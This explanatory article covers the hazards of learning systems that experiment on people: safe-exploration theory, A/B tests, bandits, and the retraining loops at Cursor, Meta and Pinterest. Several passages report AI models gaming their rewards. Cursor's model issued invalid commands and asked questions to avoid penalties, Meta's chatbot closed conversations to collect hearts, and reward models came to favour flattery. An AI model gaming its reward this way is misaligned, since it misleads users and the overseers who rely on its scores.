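# Social hazards of exploration: when learning systems try out actions on people

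## What exploration is, and what a fatal state means for a machine

In machine learning, exploration means choosing an action to learn its effect, even though another action looks better on current knowledge. Any system that improves by trial and error must explore to some extent. When the system controls a machine, a bad trial can break the machine. Many learning systems now choose the messages, recommendations, offers and prices that people see, and adjust to how people respond. A bad trial by one of these systems can mislead someone, drive them away, or leave them worse off for a long time. These harms are the social hazards of exploration. Engineers developed most of the vocabulary for dangerous trials while working with turbines, helicopters and rovers. Much of that vocabulary also applies to trials on people, but several of its assumptions do not.

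### Learning how often to message someone

Suppose an app sends its users reminders and has to learn whether to send them once a week, once a day or three times a day. Its designers choose a number for the system to maximize, called the *reward*, such as how many times a user opens the app in a week. The system's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each situation. For example, the policy might be to send everybody one reminder a day, or to send one a day except to users who ignored the last five.

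Suppose users open the app 2 times a week on average with weekly reminders and 3 times with daily ones. The app has also tried three reminders a day on four users, who averaged 2.5 opens a week. Daily reminders look best, and sending them *exploits* the data the system already has. But with only four users tested, the true average for three a day could be 4. To find out, the app has to send three a day to more people, some of whom will probably hate it. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the benefit to the system as information that could change which action appears best.

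A *bandit*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), is the simplest learning method that makes this trade. It keeps a running average of the results for each option and shifts towards the options that do best. One common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks the best-looking option most of the time and a random one in a small fraction of cases, say, one in ten. Over 10,000 decisions, that makes 1,000 random picks, about 333 of them three-a-day. Another rule, R-max, treats any option it has not tried enough as though it gave the maximum reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how learning systems cause accidents, points out that neither rule does anything to avoid dangerous situations.

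A simple bandit also treats each decision as a fresh start, even though its earlier actions affect how users respond later. Fuller forms of reinforcement learning track *states*, which are descriptions of the current situation, and how each action moves the system from one state to another. "Has switched notifications off" is a state, and sending three reminders a day presumably makes it more likely. "Has deleted the app" is another, and reminders can't reach a user in that state.

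### Fatal, supercritical, critical, safe

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues gave names to the states that an exploring system should avoid. They worked mostly at Siemens and had industrial plants in mind.

Their definitions start from a single step, or *transition*: a state, an action, the reward that follows, and the next state. A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a set safety threshold, τ. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. Nothing bad need have happened yet in a supercritical state, but it is too late to be sure of preventing it. A state is *critical* if the system can still get out, but at least one available action risks a fatal transition or a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*, which means that no single action taken there can do irreparable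 damage. (People also speak loosely of a "fatal state", meaning any state that a system must not enter because what is lost there cannot be restored.)

Exploring safely then takes two components. One is a *safety function*, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the system took a given action and then immediately went into retreat. If that estimate stays above τ, the action is fit to try. The retreat is the other component, the *backup policy*, a way of acting that leads back to known safe ground. Many plants already have a basic controller that can serve. Where none exists, Hans and colleagues proposed to learn one with a changed objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of future rewards, whereas the backup policy maximises the worst single reward still to come:

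$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the lowest reward $R$ the system would receive from that point on if it landed in the worst possible next state $s'$ and made the best choices after that. With both components in place, the system starts in a safe state and widens the explored area level by level.

### A turbine that runs well until nobody can save it

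Hans and colleagues tested the scheme on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. High output brings on "humming", a disturbance in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine if it becomes too heavy. The simulation has two quantities, fuel $f$ (between 0 and 1) and humming $h$, and at each step the controller can lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. With $f'$ as the new fuel level, the new humming and the reward are

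$$h' = \max\left(2f'h,\ \frac{f'}{5}\right), \qquad r = 4f'^2 - \left(\frac{h' - f'/5}{5}\right)^2$$

and the threshold τ is −1. More fuel earns more reward. Humming hardly matters while it is small, because the formula squares it after dividing by five. But each step multiplies the humming by $2f'$, so above half fuel it grows, and it dies down only below half.

The turbine starts at fuel 0.50 and humming 0.10, where it can run indefinitely, and the controller raises the fuel at every step. The table shows the run from fuel 0.80 onward. After fuel reaches 0.90, the controller cuts it as fast as it can.

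| Action | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise | 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 |
| raise | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 |
| raise | 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 |
| cut | 0.85 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| cut | 0.80 | 4.80 | 1.70 |
| cut | 0.75 | 7.20 | 0.26 |
| cut | 0.70 | 10.08 | −1.99 |

When the fuel reaches 0.85 on the way up, the turbine is in a critical state. If the controller starts cutting fuel then, the reward falls to about −0.23 before recovering. If it holds the fuel steady for even one step, cutting afterwards is too late. If it raises the fuel once more, it gets the highest reward of the whole run and enters a supercritical state. From there, cutting at every step keeps the humming as low as the rules allow, but the fourth cut still brings a fatal transition. The reward was no warning, since it rose at every step up to and including the one that made the fatal transition unavoidable.

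The safe scheme avoided this. Hans and colleagues ran it with a ready-made backup policy (raise the fuel at 0.4 or below, otherwise cut) and again with one learned from 324 recorded steps by a teacher. Neither run met a fatal transition. The learned backup policy was less good, so the system ruled out some harmless actions and explored a smaller area. The operating policies that came out of the data earned between 1.132 and 1.166 per step on average, against a best possible 1.166. (So the 3.14 in the table was never a level at which the turbine could have stayed.)

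Hans and colleagues considered the problem "essentially solved" once a safety function and a backup policy are available. Their claim depends mostly on that condition, which the simulation easily meets.

The engineers know the threshold before they begin, and the damage signal arrives at the next step. There is a tested way back to a safe state. The turbine also follows the same equations no matter how often the controller probes it.

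The reminders app has none of this. Nobody knows how many messages it would take for a particular user to stop trusting it. Irritation may build for weeks while the user keeps opening the app, and the app can't measure irritation the way the turbine can measure humming. An apology or a month without messages might win the user back, but nobody has tried either on this user. The user also remembers earlier messages, which slightly changes how they respond to the next one.

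### Ergodicity, or whether a mistake can be undone

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that environments are *ergodic*, meaning that a system can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. This assumption rules out fatal states. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) explain informally in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption is convenient because it lets an algorithm explore simply by heading for the states it has visited least. Most physical systems violate it. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot return to flight.

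Moldovan and Abbeel therefore proposed to enforce what others had assumed. Their system may explore only with policies that keep the way home open. If it follows an exploring policy from a home state $s_0$ and somebody calls it back at a time $T$, there must be a return policy that meets the condition

$$\Pr(\text{the system gets back to } s_0) \geq \delta$$

where δ is a safety level that the user sets. Checking whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so they solve a stricter version of the condition that a computer can handle. The price is that the system sometimes turns down exploration that would have been safe.

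Moldovan and Abbeel also show why some simpler definitions fail, and two of their counter-examples apply closely to people. One shows that a list of forbidden states or actions is not enough, because the same action can belong to a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on how often the system repeats it. A reminder that is harmless once, for example, may not be harmless the tenth time that day. In the other, the system could return from either of two possible worlds, but the way back lies in a different direction in each, and the system does not know which world it is in. Going out is therefore unsafe. They fault the method of Hans and colleagues on similar grounds, because it assesses safety from the best estimate of how the system behaves and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

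A threshold alone also does not guarantee a safe way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a simulated Mars rover that fails on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. A rover that checks only the slope ahead will never attempt a steep one, but it can still drive into a spot from which it has no safe move. The assumption of ergodicity seems less plausible for people than for rovers. Someone who discovers that an app has lied cannot return to not knowing it. At best, they can reach a state that is as good in the respects that matter, and deciding which respects matter requires formal criteria that were unnecessary for the turbine.

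### Trials that change whoever they test

Researchers who build software agents for games and negotiations encountered the social version of this problem early. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, studied an agent that tries to work out its opponent's strategy while playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate, and each gains in the short run by betraying the other. The agent scores every move on what it earns in the long run and on what it reveals about the opponent. Looking ahead matters because some strategies cooperate until the first betrayal and then never again. An agent that betrays such an opponent once to test it learns how it responds but loses all future cooperation. In the terms used for the turbine, that single test puts the agent in a supercritical state.

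Chalkiadakis and Boutilier built the same concern into reinforcement learning. In their model, an agent weighs how its action will influence other agents' later choices, as well as the usual reward and information. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, still listed safe exploration of other agents among the field's open problems. They warn that exploratory actions may change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways. Methods for designing experiments offer limited help because they usually assume that the experimenter already knows the penalty for each query and its possible outcomes. With another agent, the long-term penalty is unknown in advance, and there may be "no crisp definition" of an outcome. Look-ahead methods that account for such effects become too slow to compute in complex settings.

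In 2016, Bird, Barocas and colleagues connected this work to customers, who had not been its subject, in the workshop paper *Exploring or Exploiting?*. The paper is about autonomous experimentation, in which systems run trials on users without a person designing each one. They argued that its particular risks had received too little attention, although companies were already trying such techniques on a massive scale, and that the questions were urgent because they extended to transport and healthcare. Their talk slides apply three principles from research ethics: protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them, and distributing that risk fairly. The last is easy to overlook, but when a bandit reaches a good policy after 1,000 bad picks, later users benefit from the bad picks that earlier users received.

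Tuning a reminder schedule by trial and error seems to be an experiment on the people who receive the reminders, even when the aim is only to improve the system. *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* argues that tests with this aim are increasingly experiments on humans because they systematically vary what users experience, and it counts automated explore-exploit algorithms among them. Calling these trials experiments does not settle which of them are wrong, since most variations in a reminder schedule harm nobody.

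### Harm while learning, and harm from what was learned

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, so that the system does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Or the objective may be right, but the system does harm through actions it tries before it has learned enough. Only the second kind is a problem of safe exploration. For example, an app might send three reminders a day, which wears people down. If it sends them because it has not yet learned that they have this effect, further learning will end the harm. If it has learned this and sends them because worn-down people open the app more, further learning will make the harm worse.

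Amodei and colleagues note that engineers often hard-code safeguards against disasters during exploration. For example, a helicopter's software may override the learner close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. They doubt that it will work for a system running a power grid, and they suggest test environments that cover "both physical and abstract catastrophes". Losing a user's trust would presumably count as an abstract catastrophe.

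The sorting assumes that learning stops before use begins. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) looks at real accidents and finds products whose learning continued during use. Tesla trained new models on data from cars it had already sold and sent the updates back to the whole fleet. Uber logged thousands of miles on public roads with test drivers, and in March 2018 one of its test vehicles killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The paper describes such products as effectively in public beta-testing, with other road users carrying part of the risk.

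An app that retrains every night on the day's responses is in the same position. A user who gets three reminders on Tuesday may be getting them as a random trial or because the app chose them based on Monday night's update. The user cannot tell which, and the company can tell only if it recorded which choices were random. Either way, Tuesday night's training data will include the response of someone already affected by earlier reminders. Running fewer random trials would reduce the harm the app does because it doesn't yet know the effects of its actions, but it would not fix a reward that increases when the app wears people down.

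## How products try things out on their users

To learn whether three reminders a day work better than one, a company can run an *A/B test*, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. It can also use a bandit, an algorithm that shifts users towards the better schedule as results arrive, or retrain the model behind the reminders on how people have responded to them. Large companies use all three methods, and often run an A/B test before launching a new bandit or retrained model.

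### A/B tests

In an A/B test, the company changes one thing, assigns users at random to the old or new version, and compares the two groups' average results. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike, so a difference too large to be chance should come from the change. In a typical set-up, *DIRECTOR* (2026) compared two ways of ordering videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, using two groups that each had 10% of the traffic for seven days.

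*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, and most last two weeks or less. The standard problem is to use seven days of data on clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how many people will use the product daily in six months. Companies can't wait six months for every test, so they mostly use the short-run effect on a measure as their estimate of the long-run effect. This crude method is often hard to beat. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But a test can lead to the right launch decision without measuring anything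 that matters to a particular user.

Somebody also has to decide when to stop a test. An analyst who checks the results every morning and stops at the first significant difference will report many effects that don't exist, because noise can produce a significant result at any check. The usual remedy is to fix the length in advance. *Let Them Peek* (2026) instead proposes planned checks with a stopping rule for each, which cut the expected length of a test by 43.1%, enough to run 76% more tests on the same traffic. Shorter tests expose fewer people to a bad version, but they also leave less time for slow effects to appear. When a test ends, people normally weigh its estimates against other advantages and drawbacks before they launch anything.

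Some companies now give parts of this work to AI agents. In the system that *AgentX* (2026) describes, also at Kuaishou, agents propose changes to the recommender, write the code, launch the A/B tests and judge the results. Over three weeks they turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit to launch, which together raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. A change fails its test if it worsens any of certain protected measures, called guardrails. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement, in which agents run the preliminary trials and humans control live tests and full launches. It also reports a failure that any automated tester could have. The system promotes a variant that did well by luck and uses it as the baseline for the next comparison, so reported gains accumulate that nobody can reproduce.

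### Bandits

An A/B test keeps the split between its groups fixed. If three reminders a day start driving people away on the second day, the test group keeps getting them until the test ends. A bandit algorithm would start moving people off that schedule once the departures appeared in its data. It also usually chooses an option on each occasion instead of once per person, so the same user may get one option in the morning and another in the afternoon.

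*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a bandit that chooses thumbnails for games on Roblox, a gaming platform. It uses *Thompson sampling*. For each thumbnail, the system keeps a probability distribution over its success rate, which is the share of people who see it and go on to play for a minimum time. To choose a thumbnail, the system draws one random number from each distribution and shows the thumbnail with the highest draw. Then it updates the distributions with the results. A thumbnail with little data has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be shown. As data accumulate, the distribution narrows and weak thumbnails stop getting the highest draw.

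The trouble is what to assume about a new thumbnail. A common default treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Suppose the best existing thumbnail has a well-established success rate of 2%. The newcomer's draw will then beat it about 98 times in 100. Real systems update in batches, often two to eight hours apart, so a poor picture could take almost all the traffic for hours before the bandit learned anything from it. Zhao and Zhao instead set the newcomer's starting distribution so that

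$$P(X_{\text{new}} > Y_{\text{best}}) = \varepsilon$$

where $X_{\text{new}}$ and $Y_{\text{best}}$ are the two draws and people choose ε, the newcomer's chance of beating the current best.

Roblox tested this for 20 days, randomising by game because all the players of a game supply data to the same bandit. Under the old system, which discarded its past results whenever a thumbnail was added, 64.1% of showings went to thumbnails that did not end up winning. That share fell to 52.1% with ε at 3% and to 50.6% with ε at 10%. New thumbnails became the winner equally often at both settings, so 3% was enough to find the good ones. Roblox launched the 10% version, partly because it settled faster in complicated cases and partly because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt neglected.

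Nobody has to stop this bandit. It usually shifts most of the traffic to the winning options within a day, and people set only the reward and the exploration rate, ε. Many production recommenders use simpler rules such as epsilon-greedy because they are easier to build. The operator must then choose how many users get a random item, as *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) points out. A company may also run an A/B test on the bandit itself. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) tested a bandit that reorders the rows on a shopping page against a fixed order. The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of traffic, split evenly between the two versions, and the bandit was judged mainly on clicks.

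A bandit that chooses an action separately for each occasion can't easily measure effects that build up in a person. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) deals with this by keeping permanent groups of users on fixed numbers of advertisements, from one to six, while an adaptive rule sets the number for everybody else. The fixed groups give the company a standing comparison, but a user in the six-advertisement group keeps getting six even after the adaptive rule has learned to show fewer.

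### Retraining on what users do

Retraining changes the model in many small ways at once, without anyone listing the options to compare. *User feedback signals* (anything users do that the company turns into reward) help determine which changes are kept.

The coding company Cursor tries out new versions of its model on users unusually quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it on standard tests, and releases it. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The argument for learning from live users is that programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers.

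The model also found ways to get reward without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed and changed the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make such exploits more likely to be caught, because people trying to get something done will complain. That seems right for code, which has to run, but users may not complain about a compliment they enjoy.

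Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI chatbot on a signal closer to enjoyment, the heart that users can put on a reply. Users leave one on about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a *reward model* to predict whether a reply will get a heart, and used its score alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. A small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28%, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. Users often leave a heart as a conversation closes, so the model learned to close conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. Hearts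 increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

The fullest public account of such a loop comes from the same company. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight went to the public between August 2024 and spring 2025. The stated aim was to increase engagement, which they define in two ways:

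$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which user $i$ engaged at all. $S_i$ is how much the user engaged over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user engaged that week and 0 otherwise. Breadth rises when people engage on more days, and depth rises when active users do more. Depth excludes people who were inactive that week, so losing light users could raise it, although breadth would then fall.

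Each cycle starts when Meta deploys a version to the public and to an internal interface, where contractors and staff chat with it. Meta logs millions of real conversations, then filters out material that fails privacy or safety rules and uses clustering to discard near-duplicates. To balance the sample, it lets no character supply more than 3% of it and requires at least 10% to be first turns, since first impressions matter for engagement.

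Human annotators then read conversations, or hold their own, and rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite bad replies. Their rankings train the main reward model. It gives each reply a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that the probability of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

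Separate models predict what users will do. Nie and colleagues tried five signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes.

To train the next version, the system generates several replies to each prompt from real traffic, keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold, and trains the model to imitate it. A smaller round of training on preferred and rejected replies makes urgent fixes to safety and style. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes replies and shifts towards those the reward model scores highly. At this stage, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on older prompts.

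Finally, Meta runs an A/B test on the candidate, typically giving each group 10% of traffic and reading the results after one week. With millions of users, a 10% group presumably contains hundreds of thousands of people. Besides finished products, Meta has used live tests to compare two reinforcement-learning formulas and to evaluate a feature that lets the model send pictures nobody asked for. The version that made these unrequested pictures central, which also included other improvements, gained 2.1% in breadth.

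The table gives the results for the public versions. Changes in engagement are relative to the version in use at the time. A win rate is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old one's, on prompts from internal testers or from users.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
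| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Six of the eight versions improved on both measures, according to the figures Nie and colleagues report, although they count seven. Version 8 fell slightly on breadth, within the margin of error, and version 12 fell on depth. The gains are still large for a mature company's product. If an average active user sent 50 messages a week, an 18.2% increase in depth would mean about nine more a week.

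### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 scored highest with the reward model on user traffic but did worst with actual users. Nie and colleagues attribute this to *overfitting*. Reinforcement learning pushed the model towards kinds of replies that were too rare in the reward model's training data for its scores to keep tracking engagement. The win rate of 43.7% on internal prompts was the warning, because a real improvement should have shown up there as well as on prompts from user traffic.

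Afterwards they decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and produced the largest breadth gain of all. The gap between the two win rates seems to be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and never more than 11 for any other public version. However, one failure is weak evidence for either rule.

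The failure also made them wary of training directly on what users do. They had found that the models predicting user signals could be gamed. Users skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, which rewards flattery. They compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, as in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. The ratio of positive to negative signals differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type without judging the quality of the reply. And a user in a good mood from earlier turns will approve of a mediocre reply.

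They therefore kept these signals out of reinforcement learning and used two of them, continuing and thumbs-up, only to help rank candidate replies. This removes the most direct way to game the users. But annotators still choose replies for being engaging, and the A/B test still selects versions by how much people use them. Over eight public versions, that selection amounts to a slow form of learning from user behaviour.

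Meta's safety checks work mostly on content. Automatic classifiers screen new characters, users' prompts, the model's replies and the logged conversations. The system rejects new characters that fail a required rule and sends ambiguous cases to human reviewers. Before release, a new model must pass automated evaluation and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Such checks cover one character or one reply at a time. They could catch a reply that encourages self-harm, but would probably miss a long series of individually harmless replies that keeps someone up until four in the morning.

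Nie and colleagues say the product serves entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but they report no measure of users' wellbeing. Their published results cover engagement, adherence to character instructions, style, needless refusals and standard benchmarks. The closest measure, "positive sentiment", describes the tone of the model's replies. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less, so a version that raised engagement by making some users dependent on it would have looked like a success.

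### Pinterest's rewards for coming back

Training a recommender for long-term return might seem to protect users, since people presumably don't keep returning to something that makes them miserable. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, tried this at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Returns are rare, late and hard to credit to any one recommendation, so they looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts them. They took users who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for what distinguished the roughly 4% who were active at least three days a week over the next two weeks. Saving pictures and following chains of related ones predicted return, but skimming many topics did not once they accounted for how many pictures a person had seen.

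They turned these findings into two rewards, one for deeper sessions and one for engaging with content outside a user's established interests, and a penalty for pictures that people open and abandon almost at once. Tests on the home page used 1.5% of total traffic and ran for three to four weeks. The deeper-session reward raised the number of successful sessions, meaning visits with at least one meaningful action, by 0.36%. The reward for new interests raised the share of weekly users active in two or more areas by 0.18%.

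Pinterest at first penalized any picture that a user abandoned within one second, and the home page's overall numbers improved. Longer measurement showed that less frequent users were engaging and returning less. A quick glance apparently means something different from them, so Pinterest lowered their threshold to half a second, and the trends for both groups became positive. The average over all users had hidden the loss, and a shorter test would have missed it. Even after the change, Pinterest was measuring whether people came back, which is only loosely related to whether they were glad they did.

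### How much traffic exploration gets, and what it buys

Companies seldom publish how much of their traffic goes to exploration overall. Individual tests give some idea.

| Test | Share of traffic | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters (Nie and colleagues) | typically 10% per group | 1 week |
| Kuaishou's video feed (*DIRECTOR*) | 10% per group | 1 week |
| Shopping page (*Designing for the Next Click*) | 15% per group | almost 2 weeks |
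| Pinterest's home page (Wang and colleagues) | 1.5% | 3–4 weeks |

A small share of a product's traffic can still be a lot of people. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a test on a Google short-video platform with billions of users and gave each group 0.3% of the traffic. For every one billion users, 0.3% is three million people.

Some exploration never ends. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that reserves some traffic for new items and spreads billions of showings over millions of them. It does this because a recommender trained on past clicks favours what people have already clicked. A new video has no clicks, so the recommender doesn't show it, and it can't get any. The system predicts how many showings each item needs before the ordinary recommender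 can pick it up, and keeps some traffic even for items with poor prospects in case the prediction is wrong.

The benefits of exploration are hard to see in an ordinary A/B test because both groups draw on the same catalogue, so a good video discovered through the test group soon reaches the control group too. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the videos as well as the users. In one group, the recommender reserved places for new and little-seen videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group found a substantial audience after they stopped receiving reserved places, and the increase was about the same for moderate and huge successes.

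To find out whether users gain from a larger catalogue, Google hid a random part of it from some users for four weeks, with 5% of traffic in each group. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. Google deliberately gave those users a worse product to measure how much worse it was. It is plausible that a larger catalogue would help just as a smaller one hurts, but the experiment didn't test that. A six-week test of a bandit gives more direct support. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. "Satisfied" here is a prediction from a model of survey answers, which is still closer to asking people than counting their clicks.

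Learning from live use can also fix failures that the designers didn't anticipate. Meta found from its traffic that its characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. After it collected new training data to address the problem, the share of replies in the right language rose from 62% to 86% within two versions. A company that never tried anything new on its users would have avoided version 12, but it also couldn't have confirmed that a repair like this one worked for the people who needed it.

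## When people leave or lose trust

A user's departure is the clearest fatal state for a system that acts on people. When someone deletes the reminders app for good, the company can see when it happened but learns nothing more from that person. Researchers call this *abandonment* and have worked out how a platform should explore when any step might cause it.

### One step above a hidden limit

In *Learning with Abandonment*, Johari and Schmit (2018) study a platform that gains by doing more of something, such as sending newsletters, until the user has had enough. Each user has a tolerance θ that the platform can't see, but the platform knows the share of users, $F(x)$, whose tolerance is below any level $x$. At each contact it picks an intensity $x$. If $x$ is within the user's tolerance, the platform earns a reward $r(x)$ and the user stays. If not, it earns nothing and the user leaves forever.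 A reward $t$ contacts later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

The obvious plan is to start gently and push a little harder each time the user stays. In fact the platform does best by choosing one intensity and never changing it. Johari and Schmit prove this by solving for the value of the best policy, but there is a shorter argument:

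1. Until the user leaves, the platform learns only that the user is still there. It can therefore write its whole plan in advance, as a list of intensities $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ that it follows until the user leaves.
2. The user survives contact $t$ only if their tolerance is at least $m_t$, the highest intensity so far. The expected reward from that contact is therefore $r(x_t)\,(1-F(m_t))$.
3. Since $m_t$ is never lower than $x_t$, this is at most $r(x_t)\,(1-F(x_t))$. That in turn is at most $r(x^*)\,(1-F(x^*))$, where $x^*$ is the intensity that makes the product largest.
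4. A platform that uses $x^*$ every time earns exactly this maximum at every contact. No other plan can do better at any contact, so no other plan can do better in total.

The argument doesn't depend on the discount factor, so a platform that gives great weight to the distant future should treat a new user just as bluntly as one that doesn't.

Suppose the reward equals the intensity $x$, and tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward times the share of users who stay is then $x(1-x)$, which is largest at 0.5, so the best policy loses half of all users at first contact. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on all contacts add up to 10, and the platform earns an average of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 per user. If it starts at 0.25 and then moves to 0.5, it earns 0.1875 from the first contact and 2.25 from the rest, or about 2.44 in total.

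Of 100 users, the 25 with tolerances below 0.25 leave at once under either plan. Another 25 have tolerances between 0.25 and 0.5, and the gentler plan earns 0.25 from each of them before the second contact drives them away, a gain of 6.25. But the 50 who would have accepted 0.5 from the beginning yield only 0.25 at the first contact, a loss of 12.5. The same users leave under both plans, though 25 of them leave one step later under the gentler one.

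The platform accepts these losses because a departure costs it only the future rewards from that user. As an illustration that goes beyond the published model, suppose somebody charges the platform 5 for each user it loses. A constant intensity $x$ now earns

$$10x(1-x) - 5x$$

which is largest at $x = 0.25$. A quarter of users leave instead of half, and the old choice of 0.5 only breaks even. (A constant intensity is still the best plan, provided the charge is discounted like the rewards.) At a charge of 10, the platform does best by not contacting anyone. Companies have some reason to impose such a charge on themselves. Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021), in *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, cite an estimate that winning a new user costs 5 to 25 times as much as keeping an existing one. What a departure costs the user doesn't enter into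 that estimate.

Hans and colleagues ruled out any action on the gas turbine that might lead to a fatal transition. If a user leaving counted as fatal, the same rule would force this platform to set its intensity to zero, since every positive level exceeds somebody's tolerance. Johari and Schmit note that avoiding abandonment is not a hard constraint in their model, so the platform can lose any number of users if doing so increases its expected reward.

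The result also depends on each person's tolerance staying fixed. If it is redrawn at every contact, as a passing mood might be, a constant intensity is still best, but it is the one that maximises

$$\frac{r(x)\,(1-F(x))}{1-\gamma\,(1-F(x))}$$

In the example this is about 0.24. The platform should be much gentler, because a user who stays after one contact is no longer certain to stay after the next. It still loses about a quarter of its remaining users at each contact, and everybody leaves eventually.

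A new platform doesn't know how tolerances are distributed, so it can gain from probing many users, though not from probing just one. Johari and Schmit compared several ways of learning the distribution in a simulation with 2,000 users. The best was to learn the exact tolerances of the first 110 users and then fix one intensity for everyone else. That amounts to raising the intensity in tiny steps until each of the 110 leaves. The method did well partly because it assumed that the platform already knew its reward function. It is also an extreme case of the unfair burden that bandit algorithms put on early users.

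### Users who give a warning first

People often ignore a few messages before they unsubscribe. Johari and Schmit model this as *soft* abandonment. When the platform exceeds a user's tolerance, it earns nothing and sees that it went too far, but the user stays with probability $p$. Because the platform can use what it learned from the mistake if the user stays, adapting to each user is worthwhile.

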